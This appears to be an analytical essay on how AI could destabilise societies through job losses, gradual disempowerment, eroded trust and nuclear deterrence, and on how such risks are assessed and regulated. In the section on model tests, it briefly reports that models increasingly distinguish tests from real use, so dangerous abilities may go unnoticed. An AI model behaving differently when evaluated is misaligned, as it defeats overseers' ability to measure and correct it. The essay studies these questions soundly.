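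In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. In 2025 a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

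Both findings may be right. The Danish study mostly covered people who already had jobs, and its records ended before the newest systems appeared. A company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, which would affect young workers long before it changed the average for all workers. But beginners also suffer first when companies cut back for other reasons, such as higher interest rates, so the Stanford gap may partly reflect causes other than AI.

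The gap also affects a small group. If a fifth of employed people in their early twenties worked in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall in those jobs would equal about 4% of employment at that age, even if none of those affected found other work. The gap could matter more in the long run, because companies that hire no beginners for five years will lack experienced staff ten years later.

Large changes in work need not be destabilising. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the country's institutions survived. Competition from Chinese imports after 1999 eliminated perhaps two million American jobs, a far smaller share of workers, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns and came within about a decade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and employment in those towns stayed low for years, and their later work with Kaveh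 Majlesi linked the losses to more polarised voting. These effects fell short of a breakdown, but they suggest that the speed and concentration of job losses matter as much as the total.

The effect of job losses on unemployment also depends on how long people take to find new work. If an economy eliminates 2% of jobs a year, creates as many new ones, and displaced workers take six months to find them, unemployment is about one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be. If it eliminates 6% a year and the search takes 18 months, unemployment is nine points higher. Tripling both the rate of job loss and the search time makes the increase in unemployment nine times as large. Higher unemployment also makes benefits harder to fund, because claims rise while revenue from taxes on wages falls.

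*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the real cause of layoffs matters less than who or what the public blames, so blaming AI may have political effects even if it is mistaken. The paper adds that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers displaced by earlier automation. Labour-market change would therefore be most destabilising if it were fast, affected a group able to mobilise, and came before the benefits and new jobs that would otherwise soften it.

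### How small harms might add up

Kasirzadeh uses a story set in 2040 to illustrate how harms, none of which would have been fatal alone, can accumulate. Fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is routine, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information resist efforts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

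The story's reasoning is sound for ordinary breakdowns. Suppose shocks of size 100 or more strike once a century on average, and shocks of size 50 or more once a decade. A society that can absorb anything below 100 will break down about once a century. If slow damage halves its capacity, it will break down about once a decade, even though the shocks are no worse. It still has about a one-in-three chance of getting through any given decade without a breakdown, so the damage could easily go unnoticed.

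The claim that such a collapse would be permanent is harder to defend. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the global disruption from COVID-19 showed. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but it is also some evidence against permanent collapse. World output was back above its 2019 level by 2021, helped by vaccines that the same connections made possible.

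Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because theirs needs no final shock. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse an order.

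If AI does people's work better or more cheaply, firms and governments that keep people in charge will tend to lose to those that don't. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to look after them and will pursue other incentives, such as profit or control. Damage in one area then spreads to others, for example when companies that have grown rich from AI lobby for weaker rules. People might eventually be unable to influence the outcome, or even to meet their basic needs, without any AI system disobeying anyone.

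The early stages could look like prosperity. If an economy triples from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, workers still earn 60. They are no poorer, but their share of the income that shapes what the economy produces has fallen by two-thirds.

Kulveit and colleagues' best real example is the rentier state, a country that lives on income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent. The example supports their argument only in part. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Voting can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while others still staff the government and the army. There is no precedent for a society in which almost everyone is in that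 position.

A disempowered society might also be very stable. Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Such a state could survive many shocks that would topple a government today. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be primarily a loss of human control, and would be destabilising only if it removed the officials, judges and soldiers who notice mistakes and refuse to go along with them.

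### Whether societies would adapt

Jedlička objects that accounts like these include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. People threatened by new machines have usually resisted. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 striking American screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour protections perhaps softening shocks that hit other countries harder.

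Past resistance to machines offers less comfort than Jedlička suggests. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the mills mechanised anyway. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. In his own alternative scenario, the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set people who depend on the technology against those who lose by it, a break he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, a slow economic change could produce a sudden political crisis well before the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

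Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem may not be enough, because some remedies move it elsewhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and proposes managing much of the risk by making sure those needs are met. But if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. This dependence would be dangerous, but much less so than destitution, and it would leave more time to correct mistakes.

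They also expect countries that hold back to lose out to competitors. How much they lose depends on how much growth they give up. After 30 years, a country that grew at 2% a year instead of 3% would have an economy about a quarter smaller, and people in many European countries have lived with incomes about that far below American ones. If other countries grew at 13% while it grew at 3%, it would have about 6% of their output per person after the same period, and few governments could accept that for long. The argument is therefore much more persuasive if AI brings explosive growth than if it brings an ordinary boom.

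### Whether the claim can be tested

Even if small harms are adding up, it may be hard to say how much AI contributed. In Kasirzadeh's blackout scenario, investigators could trace the cyberattack but would struggle to show that years of fakes had made the riots worse. Doctors have a similar problem with smoking. They usually can't prove that it caused a particular patient's cancer, but comparisons of many smokers and non-smokers showed that smoking causes cancer. Such comparisons are harder for AI because there are far fewer countries than smokers, and no country is free of AI. Researchers can still compare regions or industries that adopted AI at different times, although people and money move between them, which makes the comparisons less reliable.

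A more serious objection is that believers can make the claim impossible to refute by treating quiet years as a sign that damage is building up unseen and a crisis as a sign that it has surfaced. Kasirzadeh answers a related complaint, that accumulation is too complex to predict, by calling for monitoring of critical thresholds. But she leaves the thresholds to later work, and without them her version is more a reason to watch for trouble than a prediction.

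Kulveit and colleagues come closer to a testable claim. They propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the complexity of new laws and how well democratic processes still influence policy. Labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be easy to see. A fall alone wouldn't prove them right, since monopolies or weaker unions could also cause one. But if AI did half of a country's paid work for a generation and its government answered to voters as much as before, that would be strong evidence against their central claim.

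Researchers could also test whether a society's buffers are shrinking by measuring how quickly it recovers from small disturbances, such as power cuts, bank failures or false rumours. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, though this slowing can be absent before a tipping point or occur without one. If a city took three days to recover from a power cut in one decade and nine days to recover from a similar one in the next, its buffers would probably have weakened, even if no shock had yet overwhelmed them. Steady or falling recovery times would be evidence against hidden accumulation.

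## How these risks have been assessed

Researchers and officials have assessed these risks by classifying them, tracing how they could lead to harm, holding expert workshops, making forecasts, testing AI models and surveying the public. None of the main assessments gives a probability that AI will destabilise a society. The methods are used to answer different questions, so a figure of 5% in a forecast cannot be compared with one of 50% in an opinion poll.

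### Classifying risks and tracing their causes

Sorting risks into categories can help analysts notice dangers they had overlooked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares six AI risks on seven points, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes directly from AI or from people's reactions to it. War caused by an AI race counts as unintended and indirect, because governments would be reacting to each other's efforts to build AI. Whether a harm is direct or indirect suggests who could prevent it. A company can test its model for dangerous skills, but those tests will not stop two governments from fearing each other.

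Taxonomies don't show how likely a risk is, and people can sort the same risk differently. The paper's text leaves open whether a gradual loss of human control would come from AI that works well or AI that fails, but its summary table lists only AI that works well as the cause. Common labels also vary in meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risk" for harm from the wide use of AI across society, including the effects of companion apps. The EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

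Pathway models set out the steps between a danger and the harm, to show where someone could intervene. The same paper gives a fairly concrete path for biological weapons, in which an attacker uses an AI design tool to help design, produce and release a biological agent. Its path to war is much vaguer. It begins with a "destabilized geopolitical environment", and the trigger could be "any event", which leaves little to monitor. The paper assigns no probability or severity to any of its paths.

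SIPRI describes a more specific path to nuclear war, in which one state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The attacker may want only to weaken its opponent's conventional forces, but the opponent responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a cyberattack during a war, a 25% chance that the victim misreads it, and a 10% chance that the misreading leads to nuclear use. The chance of nuclear use by this path is then 0.5%. But if each true probability could be anywhere from half to double the guess, the result could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 4%. The model is therefore more useful for finding remedies than for estimating the risk. For example, separate satellites for nuclear warning would make a misreading less likely, whatever the exact numbers.

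The numbers would also differ between countries. SIPRI points out that Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. In some states one leader can order a nuclear strike, and in others a group may have to agree.

### Expert workshops

Some assessments have used workshops to bring together people who each know part of the problem. In an early example, RAND gathered specialists in AI and nuclear security in 2017 to consider the years up to 2040. Some participants thought AI would never be capable enough to matter much, some wanted to keep it away from nuclear decisions entirely, and others worried mainly that an enemy would hack or deceive it. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who published the results in 2018, concluded that AI could weaken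 deterrence even if it worked badly, because rivals would act on what they believed it could do. The study is too old to be a guide to current systems, but its point about beliefs doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a similar meeting in Washington in February, attended by more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Participants identified eight areas in which armed forces could use AI, ranging from weapons research to directing nuclear forces. They thought research might be one of the less risky uses, but advising leaders could be extremely dangerous. One panellist argued that faster decisions aren't always better, because slow diplomatic channels can calm a crisis.

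Participants at the meeting did not settle whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall. They recommended judging each use separately, based on what the system does and what role people keep. This is sensible because software that predicts when a missile needs maintenance has little in common with software that recommends a target.

Participants in this workshop said that policymakers often don't know what current models can do, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. A workshop can reveal disagreements and gaps in knowledge like these, but it can't show how common a view is, because the organisers choose who attends. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, helped to organise and fund this workshop. According to the report, its views are not necessarily those of the funders or participants.

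### Forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a study of nuclear risk in 2024. It asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters.

These figures are estimates of probability, but they cover nuclear catastrophe from any cause. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could ask experts to forecast the risk with and without AI in nuclear powers' warning systems. If the forecasts were 5% with AI and 4% without it, AI would account for one percentage point of the risk. The institute used a similar method to estimate the effect of policies, and experts thought that adopting six measures together would roughly halve the risk.

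Waiting until 2045 would barely help to decide whether the experts or the forecasters were right. Someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to be right, and sees no catastrophe by then, should be only about 51% confident in the forecasters. The forecasters' track records are also a weaker guide to this longer-range question, because they come from questions that were settled within a few years.

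The institute has also asked a panel of AI experts about companionship. In 2025 the median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from about 6%. Researchers can use surveys to check this forecast within a few years, but it is about use rather than harm.

### Tests of AI models

Companies and government institutes test models on set tasks, often before release. In December 2024, OpenAI published a test of its o1 model's persuasiveness, based on posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model wrote replies to the posts, and human raters scored both its replies and those of real users for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A reply from o1 had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply.

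The result shows that o1 could write arguments that raters found persuasive. It doesn't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds, how long any change would have lasted, or what would happen if millions of people talked to the same model.

Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. More realistic tests of manipulation would raise ethical problems, since researchers might have to manipulate people without their consent. Tests on the same subject can also give conflicting results, as the nuclear simulations did for GPT-5.2.

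Testing a single model can't reveal some of these harms. People can dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes (the liar's dividend), and a government may fear a rival's AI whether or not it works well. Participants in the Washington workshop therefore wanted to test whole teams of people and AI. For a warning system, this would mean measuring how often officers catch the software's mistakes, which is more informative than measuring the software's accuracy alone but still wouldn't show how a rival government would react to the system.

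### Surveys and reports of incidents

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Half expected AI to worsen it, and 5% expected AI to improve it. These opinions don't show that AI is harming relationships. Opinions matter more directly for social trust, because someone who expects strangers to be fake already trusts them less.

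Other surveys measure how people use AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that a third of about 2,000 British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The institute also studied a forum for Character.AI users and found that during outages many posts described anxiety, low mood or restlessness. This is evidence that some people rely on the service emotionally, but people who post there are probably more attached to the service than most users.

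For its 2026 risk report, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders to rate how severe 33 global risks would be. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over the next two years. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten. In addition, 18% of respondents chose economic confrontation between states as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

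Incident databases collect reports of harm that has already occurred. They can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they also repeat mistakes in the reports. The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in such a database and doesn't represent the organisation's official views. It says that using companions "directly led to psychological harm", but cites a Stanford study of Character.AI users that found only a correlation. Anyone who measured harm by counting such entries would mistake some correlations for causes.

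| Assessment | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear catastrophe | 5% (experts) or 1% (forecasters) by 2045 | Probability, from any cause |
| Forecasting Research Institute, companionship | 15% of adults using AI daily by 2030 | Expected use |
| World Economic Forum | Misinformation ranked second over two years | Severity, as respondents judge it |
| Pew Research Center | 50% expect AI to make forming relationships harder | Opinion |
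| UK AI Security Institute | 33% used AI for emotional purposes in a year | Reported behaviour |

### What the main assessments conclude

The main reports on nuclear stability describe a serious danger from AI but don't estimate how likely it is. SIPRI concluded in 2025 that military AI could undermine strategic stability even when armed forces use it only in conventional weapons. It called the subject "relatively underexplored" and expected large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure for now. The Federation of American Scientists, whose May report drew on workshops attended by more than 300 people, concluded that AI leaves less margin for error in a crisis but doesn't make instability inevitable. The report presents its worst cases as stress tests, extreme scenarios that show where a system might fail.

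Some official bodies have been more worried about submarines. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines and argued for mobile land-based missiles. The laboratory designs warheads for land-based missiles, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make its technical argument wrong. In 2023, a British House of Lords committee also accepted that AI could threaten a state's ability to retaliate.

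SIPRI (2026) reports that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of power while the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising. According to ThePrint, the institute also expects a new arms race to be more about quality than numbers, driven partly by AI. If so, warhead counts would leave out much of that race.

Bengio and colleagues' risk chapter has eight sections, none of them on nuclear deterrence. Their report covers general-purpose AI, while much of the software that could threaten nuclear forces is specialised, such as programs for analysing sonar. The omission therefore doesn't mean they think the danger is small.

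Bengio and colleagues judge that real-world use of AI for manipulation, which bears on social trust, is documented but "not yet widespread". They also found that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective, and that people who know AI well are just as easy to deceive as others. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence sounds more worried, stating in a heading of its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that AI "can erode the shared reality". The two judgements are compatible, because the first describes how much manipulation has happened and the second describes what AI could do, but neither measures whether people trust strangers less.

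On relationships, Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with others. If 3% of 30 million users were affected, that would be 900,000 people. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the evidence on psychological effects is at an early stage. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* describes emotional and relational harms among adults and minors, but calls them correlated with chatbots and says there is little scientific evidence about minors.

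### Which harms bring formal duties

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must assess four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to society as a whole. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act.

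"Nuclear" in this list refers mainly to AI helping someone build or use a nuclear weapon, not to AI weakening deterrence. A model that refuses every question about bomb design could still weaken deterrence by helping a navy find submarines. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover software built for nuclear command.

The code's section on harmful manipulation comes closest to protecting social trust. It covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It would be much harder to apply to a general decline in trust caused by people knowing that fakes exist, since that could happen without any manipulation.

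Companies' frameworks focus on similar dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists three areas of consensus at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. OpenAI also used to track persuasion, and rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for it in August 2024. It removed the category in April 2025, when it restricted its framework to harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harms also had to be measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either sudden or irreversible.

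OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It planned to deal with persuasion through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. The criteria make sense for deciding whether to release a model, because a company needs a clear result by a certain date. But they leave out harms that build up slowly and could still be repaired, including many of the harms people fear for trust and relationships. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

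Rules on AI companions mostly protect individuals in immediate danger. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, the chatbot must also remind users the company knows to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't require companies to measure whether users see less of their friends.

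A company or regulator that tracks a risk must also decide how much of it to accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) recall that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people accept. At the experts' 5% forecast, a nuclear war that killed ten million people would mean about three expected deaths a year per million people worldwide, well below the limit. A war that killed a billion would mean about 300. The forecast covers any war that kills more than ten million people but doesn't estimate how many would die, so it can't show whether the risk meets the limit.

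Starr also distinguished the risk to each person from the risk of one event that kills many people. A society might refuse even a small chance of losing ten million people at once, even if each person's own risk was low. Khlaaf and West argue that technical experts should estimate such risks, while elected representatives and regulators decide which to accept. In their view, AI companies now do both. Their argument is strong, but lawmakers would find it harder to set a limit for distrust than for deaths, which are easy to count, because nobody has agreed how much distrust is too much.

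### Common weaknesses, and the case for assessing the risks anyway

The first weakness is the lack of a base rate, or how often similar events have happened. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, with no nuclear war in those 77 years. That record is consistent with an annual risk anywhere from close to zero to almost 4%. At 4% a year, the chance of a nuclear war over 21 years would be more than half. History alone therefore can't show whether 5% is too high or too low. It may also become a poorer guide. Global Challenges Foundation's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes escalation as increasingly unpredictable as AI, cyber, space and disinformation capabilities converge.

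Experts may also share a mistaken assumption. A report by the Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI: it is overhyped, it is a powerful but normal technology, or it may become an independent power. The report relies mainly on the last two. If military AI is overhyped, the greatest danger might be that governments trust systems that don't work.

Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. Officials who know the error rates of nuclear warning systems can't publish them for others to check. Even governments with good intelligence can disagree about what a rival has achieved. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda writes that American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts still argued about whether it was a weapons test. An AI breakthrough might leave less evidence than that.

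Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting choice as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may become stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would change a policy and whether it will arrive in time. Statistical agencies could produce useful evidence on AI companions within a few years if they started counting chatbot use in their time-use diaries now, but conclusive evidence on nuclear risks might come only from a nuclear war.

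A rough assessment can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a better crisis hotline would cut its probability by a tenth. The hotline would be worth five units on the experts' estimate and one unit on the forecasters'. If it cost half a unit, a government could justify building it on either estimate. If it cost three units, the decision would depend on which group was right, and paying for better research could be worthwhile.
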